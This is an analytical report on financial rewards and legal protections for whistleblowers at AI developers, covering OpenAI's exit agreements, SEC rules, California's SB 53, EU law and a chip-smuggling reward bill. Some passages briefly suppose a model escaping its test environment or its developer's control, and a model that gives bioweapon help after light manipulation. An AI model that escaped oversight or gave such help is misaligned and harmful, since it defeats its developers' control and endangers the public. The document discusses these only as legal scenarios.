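OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", according to Gadgetblog's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*. This did not answer the main allegation, because a former employee is likely to consult the contract they signed, not an internal policy. The exhibits to the complaint are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare all the alleged terms with the original wording.

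Five senators wrote to Altman that July. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, asked OpenAI for its revised agreements. He also asked how often employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. In October OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which it updated in January 2026. The policy recognises employees' right to report to agencies such as the SEC, but AIWI warns that its promises not to retaliate may not be legally binding.

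More than two years after the complaint, neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have announced any enforcement action over the agreements. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint and dropped it, or may still be investigating. OpenAI's changes in May 2024 would not prevent a case, because the SEC can penalise a company for agreements it has already corrected.

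### How a contract can break the law

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible violation of securities law. The rule expressly covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information that lawyers get from clients. The full text is in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*.

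An AI developer might make a departing engineer promise not to criticise it to "any third party". The SEC is a third party, so the engineer could reasonably think that the promise rules out a report to the agency. Under the rule, asking the engineer to sign can therefore count as an action to impede reporting. The rule covers any person, so it applies even if the developer's shares are not publicly traded. The SEC does not have to show that the engineer knew of any misconduct, wanted to report it or kept quiet because of the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues stress this feature because it lets the agency act before anyone has risked speaking.

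The SEC brought its first such case in 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR, whose confidentiality statement required employees to get the legal department's approval before speaking to outsiders. KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. KBR also agreed to tell employees who had signed the statement that they did not need permission to go to the authorities. The SEC penalised KBR even though the company had drafted the statement before the Dodd-Frank Act was passed.

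The largest penalty so far is $18 million, which J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay in January 2024. The case concerned agreements that required clients to keep their dispute settlements with the firm confidential. The law firm Paul Hastings therefore advises investment firms to check their agreements with investors as well as with staff.

In *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 11 SEC actions for impeding whistleblowers in fiscal 2024. That was a record, and about a third of the 32 the SEC had brought since 2011. Confidentiality agreements are so common that a company using an unlawful one is still unlikely to be penalised.

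The penalties are also small for a leading AI developer. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in early 2025, and $18 million is 0.006 percent of that. Bad publicity seems to have mattered more, since OpenAI abandoned its exit terms within a week of the Vox article and before anyone had complained to the SEC.

An employee who reports an unlawful agreement could receive between $1.8 million and $5.4 million in a case the size of J.P. Morgan's. A case the size of KBR's would fall below the threshold for an award.

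The rule also does little for people who want to warn the public, because a company can comply by adding a sentence that allows reports to the authorities while still forbidding criticism in the press. Kokotajlo wanted to speak publicly, so he would have faced much the same choice under an agreement with that exception. Congress is considering bills that would make agreements unenforceable against AI whistleblowers.

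### Why unenforceable agreements still work

Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said broad or unclear agreements discourage people from reporting, even when a court would probably refuse to enforce them. Employees may not know that the terms are unenforceable, and may have to pay a lawyer to find out. Even those who expect to win a lawsuit may fear its cost.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, told GAO that some people had refused to talk to FTC investigators or limited their cooperation because of an agreement. Others talked only after telling the company under investigation, as their contracts required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC considers contracts that impede its investigations unenforceable, but people still obeyed them.

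GAO spoke to four agencies and six organisations chosen for their experience. Its findings are good evidence that these agreements silence some people, but they don't show how many reports the government never receives because of them.

Some of OpenAI's former employees were less worried about the agreement. One, who later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had signed it but assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They could not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. Signing probably still had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping promises, partly so that AI developers would share confidential information. An agreement can therefore discourage people from speaking because they feel bound by their promise, and telling them that a court would not enforce it may not change that.

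The same person thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements and the developers' informal power did more to suppress criticism. For example, a developer can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues. Removing a non-disparagement clause changes neither the confidentiality agreements nor this informal power.

Developers still differ in how clearly they tell employees what their agreements allow. AIWI describes a January 2026 assessment in which only Anthropic got full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements could not prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, while Meta and xAI scored zero because they had published no such assurance. Employees at a company that scored zero have less reason to feel safe, though its contracts may not be restrictive.

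### Equity as leverage

Employees of a listed company can usually sell vested shares whenever the market is open, except during restricted periods around financial results. Employees of a private AI developer often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale in which the company lets them sell shares to investors. The company decides when the sale happens and who can take part, so it can punish a critic by excluding them, without taking back any of their shares.

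The former OpenAI employee at METR said there were only occasional chances to sell equity. OpenAI also refused to let this person donate the equity or give it to a colleague. Such limits leave employees with much of their wealth in one company, and the longer they stay, the more that company can threaten to withhold.

Sayidali and colleagues think a court might treat the value of private shares as speculative, which would make lost equity harder to recover than lost salary. An employee therefore cannot count on the law to replace that equity, even if the law clearly forbids retaliation.

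The table applies the break-even model to two stakes. The first is roughly what Kokotajlo risked, and the second is $6 million, which is four years of stock-based pay at OpenAI's 2025 average. The award share is 20 percent, and the last two columns show the sanctions the SEC would have to collect for the employee to break even.

| Equity at stake | Chance of losing it | Expected loss | Sanctions needed, 5% chance of success | Sanctions needed, 50% chance of success |
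|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 30% | $600,000 | $60 million | $6 million |
| $2 million | 100% | $2 million | $200 million | $20 million |
| $6 million | 30% | $1.8 million | $180 million | $18 million |
| $6 million | 100% | $6 million | $600 million | $60 million |

A written threat to cancel equity raises an employee's risk of losing it from 30 percent towards certainty, which more than triples the sanctions needed. At a 5 percent chance of success, the person with $2 million at stake would then need sanctions equal to almost a fifth of everything the SEC obtained in orders in fiscal 2026. Strong evidence greatly reduces the sanctions needed, but even with a 50 percent chance of success and only a 30 percent risk of losing the equity, the person with $6 million at stake would need a penalty as large as the record one against J.P. Morgan.

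The average SEC award in fiscal 2026, $2.4 million, would have covered Kokotajlo's stake but less than half of the $6 million stake, and most claimants get no award.

Employees with equity can also lose money even if nobody retaliates against them. If a scandal cuts a developer's value by 10 percent, an employee with $6 million in equity loses $600,000 on paper. Anonymity does not prevent this loss, and a law against retaliation does not compensate for it. Markov, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic by the time of the court declaration, still had much of his life's savings in OpenAI equity. He told Goldman he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

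OpenAI's leverage should weaken if its shares start trading publicly. The company filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, a week after Anthropic did (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Employees of a listed company can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer, although newly listed companies usually make staff hold them for the first few months. OpenAI's employees would still lose unvested shares if dismissed, and a scandal would still reduce the value of any shares they kept.

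### Disputed dismissals

Dismissal can also put an employee's unvested equity at risk, and outsiders often cannot tell why a company dismissed someone. In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had also raised concerns about child safety.

OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. The Currency quotes her as calling the allegation "absolutely false" in reply. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

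The timing fits either account. A company might invent or exaggerate a complaint to get rid of a critic, but an executive who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts because there is no public information about when the colleague complained, what the investigation found or how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against people who supported the product.

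OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers in autumn 2026 drew more attention to the problem. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), who runs AIWI, an organisation that advises people in the researchers' position, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

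Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know the facts. Suppose the employee with $2 million in equity sees a critic dismissed and raises their estimate of the risk from 30 to 50 percent. If a report has a 5 percent chance of success, the sanctions needed for them to break even rise from $60 million to $100 million. A developer that wants employees to speak up therefore has good reason to have such dismissals independently reviewed, although privacy may limit how much of the findings it can publish.

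## What an AI developer's employee can be rewarded for reporting today

An AI developer's employee can currently earn an award for reporting fraud on investors, fraud on the government and a few other offences. No American scheme pays for a report that an AI model is dangerous. A safety problem can still lead to an award if the developer lied about it to someone a scheme protects, most likely an investor.

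### Lying to investors

American securities law bans fraud by any company that sells shares, whether or not the shares trade on an exchange. In 2020 the SEC charged the chief executive of YouPlus, a private machine-learning company, with giving investors false information about its finances and customers. The Trusted Professional's *SEC Files Fraud Charges Against CEO of Machine Learning Company* quotes an SEC official as saying that private companies "must tell the truth when selling securities". The ban therefore covers OpenAI, which is still private, as well as Google's listed parent company, Alphabet.

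The SEC has to show that the company said something false, or told a half-truth that misled people because of what it left out. Saying nothing is usually lawful. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not break Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule. So a developer may be committing fraud if it tells investors it tests every model for dangerous capabilities when it has stopped doing so, but probably isn't if it never mentions testing.

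The statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. For an event that may never happen, such as an accident, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. If a developer worth $500 billion hid a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion, the expected cost would be $100 million, or 0.02 percent of the company's value. Its lawyers would argue that no investor would have cared. The SEC could reply that investors care whether executives lie, even about small sums.

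People living near the accident might see that 1 percent differently. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and harm to anyone else affects their investment only if it costs the company money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A serious danger to the public can therefore be a minor matter under securities law.

Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must also prove that the speaker made the false statement knowingly or recklessly. Under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers people who obtain money through a misleading statement, it only has to prove carelessness.

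Misleading someone other than an investor is not enough to qualify a report for a securities whistleblower award. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. *Advocates Seek to Educate AI Employees About Whistleblower Rights* (Schweller, 2023) reports that the lawyer Stephen Kohn urged insiders with evidence of a violation to report it anonymously. But keeping things from a board is not securities fraud in itself. To qualify for an award, an OpenAI employee would have needed evidence that investors had also been told something untrue.

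### The cases so far

The SEC has brought several cases over "AI-washing", exaggerating a company's use of AI to attract investors. In February 2025 it set up a cyber and emerging technologies unit whose priorities include AI-related fraud, according to Nisli (2026).

Nate, a private start-up, had a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases without human help. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that contract workers entered many of the orders by hand and that the founder knew it. He had raised more than $42 million. The SEC asked the court to make him repay his gains with interest and pay a penalty.

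In June 2024 the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as the first AI-washing case the agency filed without a settlement already in place. The article advises companies of every size to have a reasonable basis for what they tell investors about AI.

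The known SEC sanctions in AI-related cases are too small for a whistleblower award, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 over false claims about their own use of AI. In August 2026 the SEC settled with GenesisAI, which had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people for an online marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company had been careless in what it told these investors about its revenue, value and customers. Its founder agreed to pay about $109,000.

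These companies were small, and the SEC accused them of exaggerating their technology or their business. A leading AI developer has the technology, so an employee there is more likely to come across a false claim about safety or security. The closest precedents involve privacy and hacking. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of customers' data as a possibility when it knew it had already happened. A whistleblower behind a case of that size could receive $10 million to $30 million. A developer could face a similar charge if it warned investors that a model might escape its test environment after one had already escaped.

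In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for playing down how the SolarWinds hack, a large Russian spying operation, had affected them. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. Only the Unisys penalty was above the award threshold. Two of the five commissioners dissented, so whether a similar tip about an AI developer leads to a penalty may depend on who runs the agency.

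### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic published the registration statement for its share sale on 26 October 2026, and the SEC declared it effective on 18 November. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion.

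Anthropic's statements to investors were already subject to the fraud rules before the sale, but most employees never see what their company tells private investors. Now any engineer at Anthropic can read the registration statement and compare it with what they know from work. The risk section alone is 69,800 words long (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish regular financial reports, and a statement that was true in one report may be false by the next.

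Employees also gained some legal protection. If Anthropic retaliates against an employee who reported suspected shareholder fraud only to a manager, the employee now has a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though not under Dodd-Frank.

The potential awards are also larger. If the SEC found a serious lie in an offering of this size and collected a sanction of $81 million, or 0.1 percent of the money raised, the award would be $8 million to $24 million. At a 20 percent share and a 5 percent chance of success, the tip would be worth about $810,000 on average, more than the $600,000 the employee in the running example expects to lose. But $81 million would be about 7 percent of all the money the SEC obtained in orders in fiscal 2026, so few tips could lead to a sanction that big.

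Publishing a warning also makes it harder to accuse a company of hiding the danger. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so an employee would be unlikely to earn an award by telling the SEC the same thing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Even if that is right, it is a complaint about emphasis and judgment. An opinion is generally fraudulent only if the speaker doesn't hold it or makes it misleading by leaving out facts. A whistleblower would have a much stronger case with a specific statement by the company and a document that contradicts it.

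The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in an October interview that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and wanted investors to know what they were investing in. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports the interview alongside fears of a stock market bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. A tip about inflated revenue would probably interest the agency more than one about a skipped safety test.

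OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Until it publishes its own registration statement, most of its employees will find it harder to know what it has told investors.

### Other American schemes

| Scheme | What it pays for | Minimum recovery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Breaches of securities law | Over $1 million ordered | 10–30% |
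| False Claims Act | Knowingly false claims for federal money | None | 15–30% |
| Justice Department corporate pilot | Listed corporate crimes, including bribery and procurement fraud | Over $1 million forfeited | Up to 30% of the first $100 million and 5% of the next $400 million, at its discretion |
| Justice Department antitrust scheme | Antitrust crimes that affect the Postal Service | $1 million in criminal fines | 15–30%, at its discretion |

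The False Claims Act can apply to AI developers because they sell to the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer promised security controls in such a contract and billed for the work knowing that the controls didn't exist, an employee could bring a qui tam suit. If the government paid $200 million for a service that was worth $180 million without the controls, triple damages would be $60 million and a 20 percent share for the employee would be $12 million.

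The employee must show that the broken promise mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if officials knew about a violation and paid anyway, this is strong evidence that the violation did not matter. An agency that badly wants a model may pay even though it knows paperwork is missing, which would weaken the employee's case. If the contract never mentions safety testing, the employee has no grounds to sue over it.

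The Justice Department began its three-year corporate whistleblower pilot in August 2024 and added procurement fraud to the crimes it covers in May 2025. The pilot can pay up to $50 million, and only out of property that the offender forfeits to the government. It could cover an AI developer that bribed a foreign official to win a contract or cheated a federal agency, but it doesn't cover misleading ordinary investors.

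The department's antitrust scheme dates from July 2025. Rival developers that secretly agree on prices, or agree not to hire each other's researchers, could be committing a criminal offence. But the department runs the scheme with the Postal Service, so the offence has to affect the mail service in some way. Such an effect might be easy to show if the Postal Service bought the developers' products, but hard if the agreement concerned only researchers' pay.

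Several narrower schemes could apply to an AI developer as to any other company. The IRS pays for tips about large tax debts, the CFTC for tips about derivatives fraud, and the Treasury for tips about money laundering and breaches of sanctions. Bills introduced in 2025 would add rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The road safety regulator pays for information about dangerous motor vehicles and parts, but not other products. An engineer might qualify for reporting that a carmaker was hiding a fault in its self-driving software, but would not qualify for reporting a similar fault in a chatbot.

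### One skipped test, with and without an award

Suppose an engineer learns that a developer has released a model without running its usual test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The engineer has the same $600,000 expected loss as before. Whether the engineer could receive an award depends on what the developer said about the test and to whom.

**The developer lied in a share offering.** The offering document states that the company completes the test before every release. The engineer has emails in which executives decide to skip the test and leave that statement in. The statement is specific, and the executives knew it was false. The SEC would still have to show that investors cared about the test, which is easier if big customers had insisted on it. If the SEC collected $100 million, a 20 percent award would be $20 million. A 5 percent chance of that award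 is worth $1 million on average, and emails this clear should make the chance much higher.

**The developer broke its published safety framework but did not mislead investors.** Large developers publish frameworks that describe how they test and control dangerous models, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If the developer promised the test in its framework, skipped it, and admitted this before it next sold shares, the SEC has no false statement to punish. It therefore collects nothing, and the engineer receives no reward.

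California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but it gives whistleblowers no share. Even if it paid them 20 percent, reporting a violation that drew the maximum fine would add $10,000 to the engineer's expected award, assuming a 5 percent chance of success. The engineer would have to report 60 such violations to break even.

A listed company does not commit fraud merely by breaking a promise. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded shareholders by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive was breaking. The judges considered the code aspirational. A safety framework usually contains more definite commitments than an ethics code, so a court might treat it differently. If an executive told investors that the company had always followed its framework,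 the engineer would be back in the first situation, and the award could depend on a conference call remark that the engineer never heard.

**The developer tested a dangerous model and lawfully released it.** LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a model that, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone making biological weapons. If the developer discovers this, publishes the result and releases the model anyway, investors know the facts. No American law requires the developer to hold the model back, so there is no penalty to share with an engineer who reports the release. Conscience would be the engineer's only reason to accept the expected loss from reporting.

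No authority can pay a reward in this third situation, although the danger to the public may well be greatest there. The SEC's scheme exists to protect investors, so this is not a defect in it, but it limits how much the scheme can do for safety.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 resembles the third situation. Coxon had joined the company earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, and described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead. He was criticising the race between developers and didn't accuse anyone of deceiving investors. Even if he had exposed a violation, warning the public before reporting it to the SEC could have made him ineligible for an award under the D.C. Circuit's recent rulings.

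### California: protection above a threshold

Some laws protect people who report AI risks but do not pay them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important because most leading American developers have their headquarters there. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

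An employee can report a breach of these rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
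- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The bioweapon model in the third situation would probably qualify, so the law could protect the engineer even though the release was legal. A model that gave excellent advice on conventional explosives would not qualify, however many people it endangered. LawAI used that example to criticise an early draft of the bill, which set the threshold at 100 people. The final law has a lower threshold but still leaves out conventional explosives.

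SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who sees the test results in a shared folder may not. That engineer can often rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government or inside the company. SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, so reporting a skipped test that the framework requires can now count as reporting a breach of the law. Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and whether SB 53 protects the engineer who reports them still depends on the engineer's job duties.

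Trade secret law leaves a similar gap. A 2016 federal law protects people from liability for giving trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. LawAI points out that someone who reports a danger that breaks no law doesn't have this protection. The test results that would make such a warning convincing may well be trade secrets.

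SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy lists violations of the Preparedness Framework among the concerns employees can raise, and does not limit the anonymous channel to safety staff. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days but does not commit to monthly updates after that. The policy also does not mention the quarterly reports to directors that the law requires, although the company may provide them in practice.

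### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. That law protects any employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct is lawful. It has no threshold of 50 people and no list of qualifying harms. An engineer in an AI developer's New York office may therefore have better protection for reporting dangerous but lawful conduct than a colleague in San Francisco.

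In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel for anonymous tips about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The tips go straight to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for the most capable models. From 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to Cleary Gottlieb. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger.

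European law also makes some of these dangers unlawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons. If the developer in LawAI's example released its model in Europe without adequate safeguards, it could be breaking the law, even if it had published the test results.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who brings the case | Whistleblower's share |
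|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None |

The American fines are tiny compared with a large AI developer's revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Adding a reward to either state law would give a well-paid employee little reason to report unless the fines also rose.

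The EU offers whistleblowers no share of its fines, though the fines are large enough to fund large awards. A fine of 3 percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, and a 10 percent award would be $200 million. The Directive works through the laws of member states, which do little for someone employed in California. Section 1102.5 might not protect a San Francisco engineer who reported a breach of the AI Act to Brussels either, because the section covers breaches of federal, state and local law.

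## The Stop Stealing our Chips Act: rewards for reporting smuggled AI chips

Congress is considering rewards for reporting the smuggling of advanced chips, an offence that matters a great deal to the AI industry. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report breaches of US export controls, the rules on which goods and technology can leave the country and who can receive them. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

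The bill covers all breaches of the main export control law, not only those involving chips. An employee of an AI developer could earn an award for revealing that the company had sent restricted technology abroad without a licence, but not for revealing that it had released a dangerous model at home. The most likely whistleblowers work for the companies that make, ship, resell or house the chips.

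### Why smuggled chips are hard to trace

The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since August 2022, and the restrictions created a black market. The Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a ring in Texas that allegedly relabelled Nvidia shipments with the name of a fake company. In another case, prosecutors charged three people connected to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars.

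Many smugglers send the chips through a third country. A small reseller in Malaysia might order servers, supposedly for a local data centre, and then ship them to China. The manufacturer would have records of an ordinary sale, but the reseller's warehouse staff would know where the servers went. Someone who sees American chips going to China may not have seen a crime, though, because the US government has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

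The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few staff to carry out checks. In June 2025, according to Grunewald, a single officer was responsible for inspections and investigations across Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau's budget that year was $191 million. An *Issue Brief* from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, reports a 23 percent increase for 2026, to about $235 million. The bureau's work is also growing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026) reports that the department issued a rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in the chip controls.

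BIS did not itself discover the largest known failure of the chip controls. The Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei chip, concluded that TSMC had made it and told TSMC, which alerted US authorities. An insider at one of the front companies could have reported the scheme much earlier.

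After an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three people in March 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. The tip shows that insiders have useful information, but also that some will share it without the new scheme.

### The Senate text beside the SEC scheme

The bill resembles the SEC scheme but differs in several ways that affect whether a whistleblower gets paid. The table compares the SEC's rules with the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* and the House version, which Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) reproduces as introduced.

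| | SEC | Senate text | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment if the conditions are met | Must pay | May pay | Must pay |
| Minimum | Over $1 million ordered | None | Fine over $1 million |
| Award | 10–30% of sanctions collected | 10–30% of fines collected | 10–30% of fines collected |
| Several whistleblowers | Shares depend mainly on contribution | Equal shares for a joint report | Shares at the Secretary's discretion |
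| Anonymous reports | Only through a lawyer | With or without a lawyer | With or without a lawyer |
| Deadline for judging a tip | None | 60 days | 60 days |
| Progress updates | No right to any | At least every 90 days | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 |
| Ban on impeding reports | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the Senate text, anyone, including foreign nationals, can report except federal employees acting in their official role and people on certain US sanctions and export blacklists. The SEC also pays foreigners, but foreign whistleblowers matter more here because most export violations happen abroad.

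Whistleblowers can report anonymously, although the Secretary of Commerce may require their identity before paying an award. Being able to report without a lawyer would help a warehouse worker who could not find one. But anyone seeking an award must submit the information under penalty of perjury, and the bill does not explain how an anonymous person without a lawyer would do that.

BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation, which it would only have to finish within "a reasonable amount of time". Its regular updates to whistleblowers could leave out anything sensitive, including whether an investigation exists, so some would learn little from them.

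Even the 60-day deadline could be demanding. If BIS received a tenth of the SEC's 27,000 tips a year, it would have to judge about 52 a week. The Secretary could bar people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible, which would help with prolific tipsters like those who have burdened the SEC. IAPS expects insiders to send better leads as well as more of them, because they can supply documents and context that investigators lack.

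Equal shares are simple, but they could discourage people from reporting together. Suppose an engineer has the shipping records and a colleague can confirm one delivery. If they report jointly, each gets half of any award, so the engineer gains financially from including the colleague only if this more than doubles the expected award. The SEC, by contrast, could give the engineer 90 percent of an award in its own programme. The Senate text has no rule for dividing an award among people who report separately.

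### Discretion, the missing threshold and seized chips

The Senate text has no $1 million threshold, but the House version still does. The IAPS brief describes the threshold because it was written before the Senate rewrote the bill. Without a threshold, a $500,000 fine could earn a whistleblower $50,000 to $150,000. This could matter to people at small resellers, where fines are likely to be modest and salaries may be much lower than at an American AI developer.

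The Senate's wording reduces that benefit, because the Secretary "may" pay an award but does not have to. The 10 to 30 percent range applies only if the Secretary decides to pay, and the bill sets out no right to challenge a refusal in court. Britain's HMRC tax scheme has the same weakness. A whistleblower with a strong case would still have to trust officials who might come under political pressure over trade with China.

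Forfeited property does not count towards the award either. The Senate text includes forfeiture in the programme's stated purpose, but the clauses on eligibility and amount mention only fines. The House version has the same mismatch. Suppose a tip lets the government seize $50 million worth of servers and fine the smuggler $1 million. The award would be $100,000 to $300,000. If the seized servers counted, it would be $5.1 million to $15.3 million.

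### Who could lose the award or go unprotected

The bill normally bars awards for information obtained through compliance, internal audit or certain accounting work. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would hire three compliance and security officers, who could fall under this rule. As at the SEC, to qualify for an award such people normally have to report internally and wait 120 days, unless, for example, a report is necessary to prevent significant financial harm. That exception suits securities fraud but fits smuggling badly, because smuggling mainly harms national security. A compliance officer who discovers a shipment leaving next week may have to choose between stopping it and preserving a claim to an award.

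IAPS points out a drafting error in the same clause. The exceptions also apply to information obtained through a crime, so someone who stole documents could apparently qualify after telling a supervisor and waiting 120 days. The bill also does not expressly exclude the person who planned the smuggling, whereas the SEC's rules largely exclude people who planned the violation. The Secretary could refuse payment in such a case, including one where the whistleblower had staged the offence.

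An employee who warns the employer first could lose the award. Under the Senate text, information is original only if the Secretary does not know it from any other source. Companies sometimes report their own export violations in the hope of a lower penalty. If the employer did so before the employee contacted BIS, the bureau would already have the information. The SEC's 120-day grace period protects employees in this position, but the Senate text has no equivalent. The House version makes an exception for a whistleblower who was the original source.

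The protection against retaliation has a similar flaw. An employee who wins in court would get the same remedies as under Dodd-Frank, including double their lost pay. But although the ban mentions reports to an employer, it protects only "a whistleblower", which the bill defines as someone who has given information to the Secretary. The Supreme Court read similar wording in Dodd-Frank to exclude Paul Somers, who had told only his managers. The House version expressly protects people in his position, and the Senate could have avoided the problem by keeping that clause.

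Employees abroad may have no protection against retaliation. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not cover a Siemens employee who had worked in China. A court could well treat the export bill the same way if a Malaysian reseller dismissed a local employee for reporting smuggling. The Secretary could also share a whistleblower's identity with foreign police, subject to any assurances of confidentiality the Secretary considers appropriate.

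### A $150 million award or a $4 million one

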